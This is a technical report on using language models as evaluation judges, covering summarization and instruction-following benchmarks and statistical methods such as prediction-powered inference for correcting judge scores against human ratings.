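| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

By this definition, half of each group's items are hard, so the table compares the criteria but doesn't show which group is better overall. Consistency requires a judge to check each statement against the article, while coherence leaves people more room for taste. Narayanan's judge did best on consistency, which seems to conflict with the result here, but the two results use different measures. A few systems that make many errors are enough to produce a good correlation, whereas hardness takes every unexpected score into account. The judges in this study were also smaller.

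Cong and colleagues then tried to predict which items would be hard for judges but easy for people. For consistency, the most useful predictors included the length of the article and the number of digits, sentences and negations in the summary. For relevance, items with heavily compressed summaries were more likely to be of this kind. The predictions were weak. Given one item of this kind and one other, the statistical model picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may help a developer decide which summaries to send to a person first, but it isn't accurate enough to justify skipping human review of the rest.

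Residual hardness is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it includes anything the model fails to capture. The model estimates each judge's severity, but the paper doesn't list the values, so developers can't look up how strict a particular judge is. They may well need to know, because *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some judges consistently marked too many faithfulness errors and others too few.

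### What older news summaries leave out

SummEval's systems varied widely in quality. The experts' average consistency scores ranged from 3.27 for the worst system to nearly 5 for those that copied sentences from the article. Just taking the first three sentences scored 4.98. A judge can therefore correlate fairly well with the experts largely by giving the bad systems low scores.

That skill is little use to a developer choosing between two good models. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared ChatGPT's scores with people's for each system separately. For T5, one of the strongest systems, the Spearman correlation was 0.25 for coherence and 0.29 for relevance, but −0.11 for consistency and −0.01 for fluency. Experts had given T5 an average of 4.93 out of 5 for both consistency and fluency, so there were almost no differences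 for a judge to detect. But the consistency correlation reached 0.47 for another system with a high average. Still, current models write at least as fluently as T5, so a judge's overall correlation on SummEval probably overstates how well it can tell their summaries apart.

Judges also disagree with one another about individual summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared the summaries of four models in 1,200 pairings. Kappa for each pair of judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, although their overall rankings were broadly similar.

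SummEval's texts are also short. Its articles average 359 words and its summaries 63, so it doesn't test how well a judge scores summaries of long reports or meeting minutes.

### Subtle errors in newer summaries

Newer tests concentrate on faithfulness, since a fluent summary can still do harm if its source doesn't support it. *FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which people marked the unsupported passages. *FaithBench* found that automatic detectors were right only about half the time.

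Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same judges with the same prompt on FaithBench and three other datasets. The figures are balanced accuracy, so a coin toss would get 50%:

| Summaries | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| News, by T5 and similar older systems | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| By GPT-4, Llama 2 and others (RAGTruth) | 82.6% | 79.8% |
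| Meetings, by GPT-3.5 and others | 76.3% | 69.2% |
| Hard cases from ten newer models (FaithBench) | 65.9% | 68.8% |

FaithBench uses articles chosen because detectors, including GPT-4o, had often disagreed on them. This selection must account for part of the drop from the first row to the last, and an ordinary set of summaries should be easier to judge. Newer models may also make subtler mistakes, but the second row includes summaries by large language models too, and the judges did about as well on those as on the old ones.

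Tamber and colleagues raised o3-mini's accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0% by showing it the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors people had marked in them. The judge then caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. This works well for a fixed test set, where new models summarise the same articles, but not for live traffic, where there are no annotated summaries of the user's document to show the judge.

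Even careful people can disagree about whether a summary is faithful, because some disputes come from how faithfulness is defined. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article which mentions that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A summary described this as winning the Masters Tournament, which is true, but only someone who knows golf can tell that the article supports it. The researchers put such sentences in a separate category, which made up about 9% of the 2,044 sentences they labelled.

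In GPT-5's own summaries, 6% of the sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B. As a judge, GPT-5 found 71% of the unfaithful sentences across all the models, and about 70% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy was 82.5%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of faithful sentences. These results may somewhat overstate GPT-5's accuracy as a judge, because the researchers left out the gray-area sentences and had used GPT-5 and four other models to help find mistakes in the human labels.

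Even if the judge does as well as it did in the test, more than half of its warnings can be false when a summariser makes few errors. If 60 of 1,000 sentences are unfaithful, for example, the judge will catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 56 of the other 940. A person who reviews the flagged sentences can sort them out, but a developer who only counts flags would overestimate the error rate.

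A claim can also be true but unfaithful to the article. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four methods to check the claims in summaries against outside sources, and human-written summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than those by language models. Human writers more often added outside facts deliberately for context, while models more often made them up. A judge that checks a summary only against the article penalises both kinds of addition.

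### Errors that the human labels miss

These tests treat the human label as correct, which it sometimes isn't. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people apply that rule. Five open models judged every sentence in four sets of summaries, in which each summary had one human label. The researchers then combined the sentence verdicts both by the strict rule, which gives a summary with one bad sentence out of three a score of 0, and by averaging, which gives it 0.67.

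The average matched the human labels better for all five judges on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. People often seem to have accepted summaries that were mostly right. To check this, an annotator reread 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed 61 as real errors. The sample is small, but it includes mistakes that the original raters should have caught.

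Google's grounding metric applies the strict rule, while Amazon's faithfulness scale gives partial credit. The strict metric could agree less with human labels like these because it catches more errors.

SummEval's labels have similar problems. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, counted a summary as consistent only if all three experts had given it a 5. GPT-5 Mini matched these labels 88.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.9%. Calling every summary consistent would have scored 81.6%, so the models beat that baseline by only about 7 and 5 points.

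Two of the researchers then reviewed 100 of the 242 summaries on which the label and the two judges didn't all agree. The reviewers sided with the judges in 55 of the 63 cases where both judges contradicted the label. Some of the labels were surely wrong, but the procedure favoured the judges. The reviewers saw the judges' explanations before deciding, and when the reviewers couldn't agree, the judges' verdicts counted as votes. They also reviewed only disputed summaries, so any error that the experts and both judges missed stayed in the data. A fairer review would hide the explanations and include some summaries that nobody disputed.

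## LLMBar, IFEval and the accuracy of instruction-following judges

A judge is hard to prove wrong when people disagree about which chat reply is warmer or which summary flows better. Whether a response follows instructions is often less a matter of opinion. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points and gets four, the response fails, even if a rater likes it. Researchers can therefore measure a judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, instead of its agreement with a particular panel of raters.

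### Pairs with one right answer

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued that tests on which people often disagreed, such as MT-Bench, can't show whether a judge recognises a correct response. They built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers edited or dropped any pair without a clear winner. In the other 319 pairs, called "adversarial", the failing response often looks better. To make the largest group of these, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar but different one. A weak model answered the first, and the failing response was a more polished answer to the second. If the instruction asks for five quiz questions about volcanoes, the failing response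 might be an elegant explanation of how volcanoes erupt. The researchers then discarded pairs that ChatGPT mostly judged correctly and checked the rest by hand.

Experts agreed with each other on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones. GPT-4's accuracy depended on its prompt:

| GPT-4's prompt | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| The same, with a list of rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
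| Rules, with reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| Rules, plus criteria and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote itself | 96.0% | 82.8% |

The judge's rules included putting honest execution of the instruction first. These few lines raised its accuracy on adversarial examples by almost eight points. About half of that gain disappeared when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, because its reasoning often favoured the better-looking response.

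Swapping the order of the responses would not have exposed most of the mistakes. On the largest adversarial group, GPT-4 with the plain prompt gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.6% of pairs but was right only 64.2% of the time, so it must have chosen the wrong response in both orders for about 31% of pairs.

Strong judges have since improved. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, ran five newer judges on several such tests and describe LLMBar as approaching saturation, so it hardly separates good judges any more. Small judges still do poorly on it. *VERA* (2026) reports adversarial accuracy of 65.0% for a specially trained 8-billion-parameter judge and 70.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one, both below GPT-4's result with the plainest prompt three years earlier. LLMBar is therefore still worth running on a small judge chosen to save money.

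### Constraints that code can check

Some instructions do not require a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts, each containing one or more instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include word limits, numbers of bullet points, forbidden words, JSON output and a ban on commas.

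Even these checks need some leniency. Suppose a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text stop a simple program from finding the exact phrase. IFEval therefore has two ways of scoring:

- **Strict scoring** checks the response exactly as the model wrote it.
- **Loose scoring** also checks seven altered versions, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The response passes if any version passes.

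Removing the first line deals with openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but loose scoring can also pass responses that break the instruction. Suppose the limit is 50 words and a model writes 54, ending with the line "I hope this helps you decide!" Without that line, the response has 48 words and passes.

In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of IFEval prompts by strict scoring and 79.3% by loose scoring, so the choice of scoring method made little difference. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models now score almost perfectly on IFEval.

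An example from Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, shows where code has the advantage. The request is for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." In Python, one line settles the matter:

`response.lower().count("e")`

The result is 4, with one "e" in "near", one in "lone" and two in "tree", so the response fails. A judge could easily miss this because the first sentence obeys the rule and because language models process text in tokens, which often contain several letters.

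The second constraint in the same request is slightly harder to check with code. A program that counts full stops finds two sentences here, but it would also find two in "Dr. Patel arrived." So the programmer has to decide how to handle abbreviations. The third constraint, correct grammar and word usage, is better left to a judge.

Tone and audience are even harder to check. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with an unclear standard. For an explanation aimed at a five-year-old, code can measure word and sentence length, but not whether the child would understand the idea.

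Code also checks only what it was written to check. The reply "I can't help with that." satisfies a ban on commas and a 50-word limit, much as an evasive reply can pass Amazon's yes-or-no metric. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, adds a safeguard to IFEval's method by giving 0 to any response that is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. A polite refusal in the right language would presumably still pass.

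### When people and the judge read the instruction differently

A judge can also disagree with people because the instruction, or what counts as following it, can reasonably be understood in more than one way. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which studies ways to push a model towards a topic, such as trees or Winston Churchill. They wanted to know whether the model still wrote fluently and followed simple prompts such as "Tell a story".

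The judge, OLMo2-32B, scored each text from 0 to 2 on three qualities. The researchers rated about 1,200 of the texts themselves, using the judge's instructions and without knowing which method had produced each text:

| Quality | Weighted kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the topic | 0.779 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
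| Instruction following | 0.456 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

In 176 of the 371 disagreements about instruction following, the judge gave a 2 and the researchers gave a 1. Most of these texts merely refined the prompt. For example, given the prompt "Explain a belief", the model explained that a belief is a deep personal conviction. The researchers presumably expected it to choose a belief, such as belief in an afterlife, and explain that.

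This pattern accounts for most of the low agreement. If all 176 cases counted as matches, the share of identical scores would rise from 69% to 84%, about the same as for the other two qualities.

It is debatable whether the judge was wrong, because "Explain a belief" can mean "explain what a belief is" or "pick a belief and explain it", and a score of 2 is reasonable under the first reading. Overlooking four e's is an error, since that rule has only one meaning and the response breaks it. The researchers agreed well with each other, with an average kappa of 0.82 across the qualities on a shared set of 30 texts. But they had designed the study and knew what the prompts were for, so outsiders with only the written instructions might have agreed with the judge.

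A developer can check whether an unclear definition or judge error explains the disputed cases by giving them to people who didn't write the prompts. If those people disagree with each other, the definition is unclear. The developer can then add a sentence to the judge template, such as "If the prompt asks for an example, a general definition is not enough", and have the judge grade the same texts again. Any remaining mistakes on cases that the new sentence settles are judge errors.

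LLMBar contains few pairs without a clear winner, because Zeng and colleagues removed or rewrote them. A judge with 95% accuracy on it may therefore agree with people much less often on ordinary requests.

### Requests with several constraints

Many requests combine several instructions, and a judge has to identify which one the response broke. IF-RewardBench tests this with 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Some of the instructions depend on earlier turns of a conversation or on a system prompt, which is a set of instructions a developer gives a chatbot. People labelled whether each response met each constraint, except where a program could check.

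Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, was almost as good as people at identifying constraints that a response had met, with an F1 of 0.909 against 0.923. It was weaker on constraints that a response had broken, at 0.681 against 0.744. When the researchers ranked responses by the share of constraints met, Gemini's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.609 with the correct one, compared with 0.755 for people. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, and no open model scored above 0.422. The human scores are hard to match because they come from annotators who followed the same procedure that produced the labels, including an inspector who resolved disagreements.

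*MCJudgeBench* shows how a high accuracy figure can hide missed violations. It has 141 instructions with 653 constraints, drawn partly from InFoBench. People labelled 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as broken, so a judge that always answered "met" would score 85%. Seven judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched between 77% and 86% of the labels. Only three beat the 85% baseline in any setting, each by less than a percentage point.

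The judges are still more useful than always answering "met", which would catch none of the 98 failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 0.637 averaged over the three labels, which gives each label equal weight, while always answering "met" would get about 0.31. The most common weakness was giving full credit for partial compliance. If a user asks for three reasons with an example of each, and the response has examples for only two, a judge is likely to give it full credit. Lee and colleagues also ran each judge five times with some randomness. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict at least once on 9.5% of constraints without extended reasoning and 14.7% with it, even though the reasoning made it more accurate.

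### One criterion per call

A judge can assess every constraint in one call or each in a separate call. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 3,486 judgments about whether a response met a single criterion. Four models first judged whole checklists, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same models then judged each of these criteria separately. If they now agreed on a criterion, it went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their explanations, and the criterion went into a hard set if those two agreed.

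| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |

These figures are balanced accuracy. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following tests have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set. The top scores deserve some caution because people agreed with only 85% of the labels in a sample of 160, and o3 helped set the labels on which it came first.

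On a mixture of easy and hard cases, GPT-4.1 was right 82.2% of the time when it judged one criterion per call and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had selected criteria that caused trouble in checklists, and the labels in the easy set came from models judging one criterion at a time.

In a second comparison, which avoids that problem, three judges scored the same model's responses on an existing benchmark. The scores they gave ranged from 55% to 80% when they answered whole checklists without written reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they answered each item in a separate call and wrote out their reasoning.

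Reasoning also raised accuracy in RubricEval, by seven to nine points, although it had lowered GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. RubricEval's judges are newer, and they apply one narrow criterion, which gives them less opportunity to reward style than choosing the better of two responses would.

The choice of judge matters even with separate calls. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues used three judges to grade the same responses from 14 models, on tasks with a median of six criteria. On average, the models met every criterion in 68.1% of tasks according to Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% according to gpt-oss-120b and 61.2% according to GPT-5.5. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97, but their kappa on individual criteria was only 0.53 to 0.64. The comparison has no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was most accurate.

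### Dividing constraints between code and judge

Xu and colleagues recommend using programs to check format constraints and a judge for instructions about things like tone and audience. The wording of an instruction doesn't always show which kind it is. A practical rule is to use code if two programmers, working only from the text of the constraint, would write checks that agree on almost every response, and a judge otherwise.

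The request for three vegetarian dinners shows how this works, with a friendly tone added:

| Constraint | Checked by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Presented in a table | Code | The format has a fixed syntax |
| Exactly three dinners | Code | Once there is a table with one dinner per row, code can count the rows |
| Vegetarian | Judge | Some ingredients, such as Worcestershire sauce, often contain fish |
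| No nuts | Judge | A search for "nut" flags butternut squash and misses romesco sauce, which usually contains almonds |
| 30 minutes or less | Judge | Code can read the stated time but can't tell whether it is realistic |
| Friendly tone | Judge | Tone has no fixed definition |

"Do not use the word 'nut'" would be a job for code, because it concerns the text. "No nuts" concerns the food.

Even in the half of ComplexIF designed around tone, persona and similar requirements, programs decide 2,044 of the 10,003 criteria. Code is also worth using for constraints that a judge handles fairly well, because it is cheaper and gives the same verdict every time. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right about only 68.7% of disputed limits on quantity and 61.3% of disputed requirements about order.

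The division does leave the judge with the harder constraints. Wen and colleagues found that judges were better at checking numbers and formats than style or suitability for a situation. A judge's published accuracy across all constraint types may therefore overstate its accuracy on the remaining ones, where human checks are most valuable. If two people can't agree from the wording whether a response meets a constraint, as might happen with "Explain a belief", the developer should rewrite the constraint before giving it to a judge.

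## Correcting a judge's scores with a small set of human ratings

A judge's published agreement figure is a poor guide to how it will do on other data. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human ratings from 20 datasets. For categorical ratings, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 but ranged from −0.24 on chatbot safety to 0.84 on LLMBar's natural pairs. For graded ratings, its Spearman correlation averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on mathematical reasoning.

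Even similar tasks gave different results. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.59 on one collection of news summaries and 0.35 on SummEval, where an open model, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 0.54. These models are old now, and newer ones would probably have higher correlations on some datasets, but a vendor's average would still not show how much the correlation varies between datasets.

How well a judge agrees with humans also depends on who the raters are. On graded ratings, all the models in this study correlated better with non-experts than with experts, while Narayanan's judge matched SummEval's experts but not its crowdworkers. Developers therefore need some ratings of their own model's responses from the kind of people whose opinion they care about. They can use these ratings to test the judge and correct its average score.

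### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

A fair test compares the judge with a person doing the same job. Judges' scores are usually checked against the median of several human ratings, so the person's scores should be too.

He and colleagues calculate their matched baseline by holding out each rater in turn. With six raters, they compare each person's ratings with the median of the other five, then calculate a single alpha across all the comparisons. The method needs at least four raters to work well. With three, the median comes from only two ratings, and the baseline is usually about the same as ordinary agreement among people.

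The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion:

| What people rated | Judge | Judge's alpha | Alpha among people | Alpha for a held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a commit message explains why the code changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Whether code is readable | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Whether a commit message explains what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

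In the first two rows, the judge seems to score better than people, but not when it is compared with the matched baseline. The gap for readability could still be due to chance, since there were only 124 pieces of code.

Selecting disputed items by the raters' disagreement lowers the human score but not the judge's, so these items also need a separate precaution. On code summaries with disputed adequacy, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out raters by 0.43 for both Java and Python. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The person led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's advantage is therefore not evidence that it judges better than people. With six or more raters, a developer can avoid the problem by using half of them to find disputed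 items and the other half to test the judge.

Newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the best judge from the original studies in at most four of nine comparisons. For the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 and GPT-5.5 had −0.01. The comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original researchers picked them as the best of several on the same data, and the newer models used the same prompts as the older ones. Some of the low alphas may also come from strict scoring, as with fluency on SummEval. All the texts come from software development, so the results may not carry over to chat or news summaries. Still, they are a good reason to test a new judge before assuming it is an upgrade.

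### A test with 54 judges

In *Judge's Verdict*, researchers at NVIDIA ran a similar comparison on a larger scale. Three experts and 54 judges compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and graded each as wrong, partly right or right. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801. A judge passed if its scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the experts' average score and its kappa with individual experts was no more than one standard deviation below the experts' 0.801.

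Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human figure. The other four were more than one standard deviation above it, and the researchers call them "super-consistent". These four may be more reliable than a single expert, or they may match the majority and miss reasonable minority views. Their lead over the human figure is tiny, since the highest kappa was 0.813.

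The pass mark is also inexact. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754, because the researchers recalculated the human benchmark for each judge. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts, so small differences between them can change the pass mark.

Kappas near 0.8 are realistic when there is a reference answer to check against. They would be too high a target for chat, where UPHELD's raters had an average kappa of 0.33.

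### Items with more than one defensible rating

Both tests assume that the human rating is the right answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that some items have several reasonable ratings. A joke may be toxic in one setting and harmless in another. If they must answer yes or no, people and judges may choose differently even if they see the joke the same way.

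This can make a developer choose the wrong judge. Suppose 80 of 100 replies are clear, 20 could go either way, and people answer "not toxic" when torn. Judge X gets all 80 clear replies right but answers "toxic" when torn, so it agrees with people 80% of the time. Judge Y gets 10 of the clear replies wrong but answers "not toxic" when torn, so it agrees 90% of the time. Judge Y scores higher on the usual check, even though it is the only one that made mistakes on the clear replies.

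Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. A standard check selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option also works if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The "Explain a belief" texts would suit this approach, since a score of 1 or 2 was defensible for many of them.

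### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of a model's pass rate if the developer knows how often it makes each kind. Two numbers describe this:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good responses that the judge passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of bad responses that the judge fails.

A good response here is one that people would pass. The judge's passes consist of good responses it recognised and bad ones it missed:

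observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The true share of good responses is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. If 500 of 1,000 responses are good, the judge passes 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

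Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge with these error rates overestimates true rates below 75% and underestimates those above. It also makes models look more alike. If two models have true rates of 50% and 60%, the judge's estimates are 60% and 66%, which shrinks the gap from ten points to six.

Dividing by 0.6 restores the gap but also magnifies random error. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 responses, and people label another 100 good and 100 bad responses to estimate its error rates. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected rate of 50% a standard error of about 5.2 points. If the developer had instead relied only on people's ratings of 200 randomly chosen responses, the standard error would have been 3.5 points.

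Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none of them would have beaten human ratings alone. Even in the most favourable case, with unlimited judge calls and a true rate of 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses needs an accuracy of about 85% to match human ratings alone. GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on an easier benchmark. The correction makes most sense when a developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them on many later datasets.

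A weak judge can make the corrected rate useless. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can also be negative. For the judge described earlier, an observed rate of 25% gives a corrected rate of −8%. In a small sample that could be chance, but in a large one it means that the error rates don't fit the data.

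### Adding the average difference between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the error rates. The developer measures how much higher or lower people score than the judge on a small labelled sample, then adds the difference to the judge's average on the rest:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the labelled set

Suppose the judge passes 72% of 2,000 responses. On another 200 responses, people pass 60% and the judge passes 70%. The human pass rate is 10 points lower than the judge's on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 is 62%.

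To calculate the standard error, the developer also needs to know how often people and the judge disagreed. Say that the judge alone passed 13% of the 200 responses and people alone passed 3%. The human-minus-judge difference is then −1 for 13% of the responses, +1 for 3% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.13 + 0.03 − 0.10² = 0.15. The formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, adds the uncertainty from the two sets:

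standard error = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 2,000 + 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.029

The standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human ratings alone. The developer would have needed about 280 human ratings to get the same precision without a judge. More judge calls would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled responses. Even with unlimited calls, the standard error would be 2.7 points.

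A tuned version adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average on the labelled set + weight × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's ratings follow people's. Here it is about 0.65, which gives 60% + 0.65 × 2 points = 61.3%. These are the results of every method on the same data:

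| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 1.0 |
| 200 human ratings alone | 60% | 3.5 |
| Correction for error rates | 63.2% | 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | 2.9 |
| Tuned version | 61.3% | 2.7 |

The judge alone looks the most precise, but its standard error leaves out the bias of about ten points.

Chen and colleagues proved that, at least in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction for error rates unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with about 40 to 50 labelled comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction for error rates. The usual formula gives about 23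 to 26 points for that many human votes alone, so the judges added nothing useful. Both judges predicted the votes poorly, with sensitivity and specificity that summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1.

Prediction-powered inference also works for scores from 1 to 5. If the judge's average is 4.1 and people score the labelled responses 0.4 points lower on average than the judge does, the estimated average human rating is 3.7. When the judge is accurate at one end of the scale and generous at the other, Chen and colleagues get narrower intervals by estimating the average human rating for each judge score separately.

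Neither correction improves individual verdicts. The 62% estimate doesn't show which of the judge's passes were wrong, so it can't help a developer filter out bad replies. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than 100 human ratings to improve the scores of individual outputs. A language model writes candidate criteria, the system adds relevant measures from a collection of 48, and a regression weights them to predict the human ratings. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, this raised Kendall's tau with human ratings of product descriptions from 0.27 to 0.38. With GPT-4o-mini on travel plans, tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03, though the margins of error were wide. A developer who fits weights this way needs separate human ratings to test the result.

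### When the data, the model or the judge changes

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled responses are sampled at random from the same kind of responses as the large set. Labelling only responses the judge has passed breaks this assumption badly, because the human ratings can then only lower the score. Choosing which items to label next after seeing earlier results can also invalidate the standard error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier ratings.

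The correction for error rates makes a different assumption, which is that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a developer labelled responses when the true rate was 50% and the judge passed 60%, again with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Here is what happens if they reuse those labels in two new situations:

| New situation | True rate | Judge's rate | Corrected with old error rates | Corrected with old difference |
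|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives more good responses | 75% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Bad responses become more convincing, and specificity falls to 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

In the first case, the old error rates still work, which is Lee and colleagues' main argument for using them. The old difference of −10 points is wrong because the judge now makes fewer false passes and more false fails. In the second case, both corrections fail.

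In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe real example of the second problem. Two judges graded answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly ahead by 4.8 points. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, was much better at grading Qwen's answers, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to 1.53 for Qwen and 1.18 for Gemma 3.

The raw scores wrongly put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the deficit to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval from 11.7 to 34.1. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at 13.7 points. With twice as many labels, its interval of 8.2 to 18.5 points did not include the true lead.

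A shared correction can mislead even when the judge's error rates are similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the same judge graded both models about equally well, and their true scores differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. Labeling some responses from each model is therefore safer for close comparisons.

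Switching to a new judge or template takes less work because the human ratings remain valid. The developer only has to run the new judge on the labelled responses and recalculate the correction. Switching to a new panel of raters is a bigger change, because the corrected score estimates the ratings a particular panel would give.

For pass rates and win rates, comparing one judge's ratings with human ratings of the same items provides enough data for both methods. AutoSxS's human-preference check, for example, reports the four counts.

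### Choosing a correction and reporting it

Recent papers agree that raw judge scores need correcting but differ on the method. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for error rates because it still works when the share of good responses changes. Chen and colleagues prefer tuned prediction-powered inference because it is more precise, and Fiedler found it the most dependable of the methods he tested. Tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice for most developers, since they can usually draw a fresh random sample of the responses they want to evaluate. The correction for error rates is more useful when they have only an old labelled set and good reason to think that the judge still makes mistakes at the same rates.

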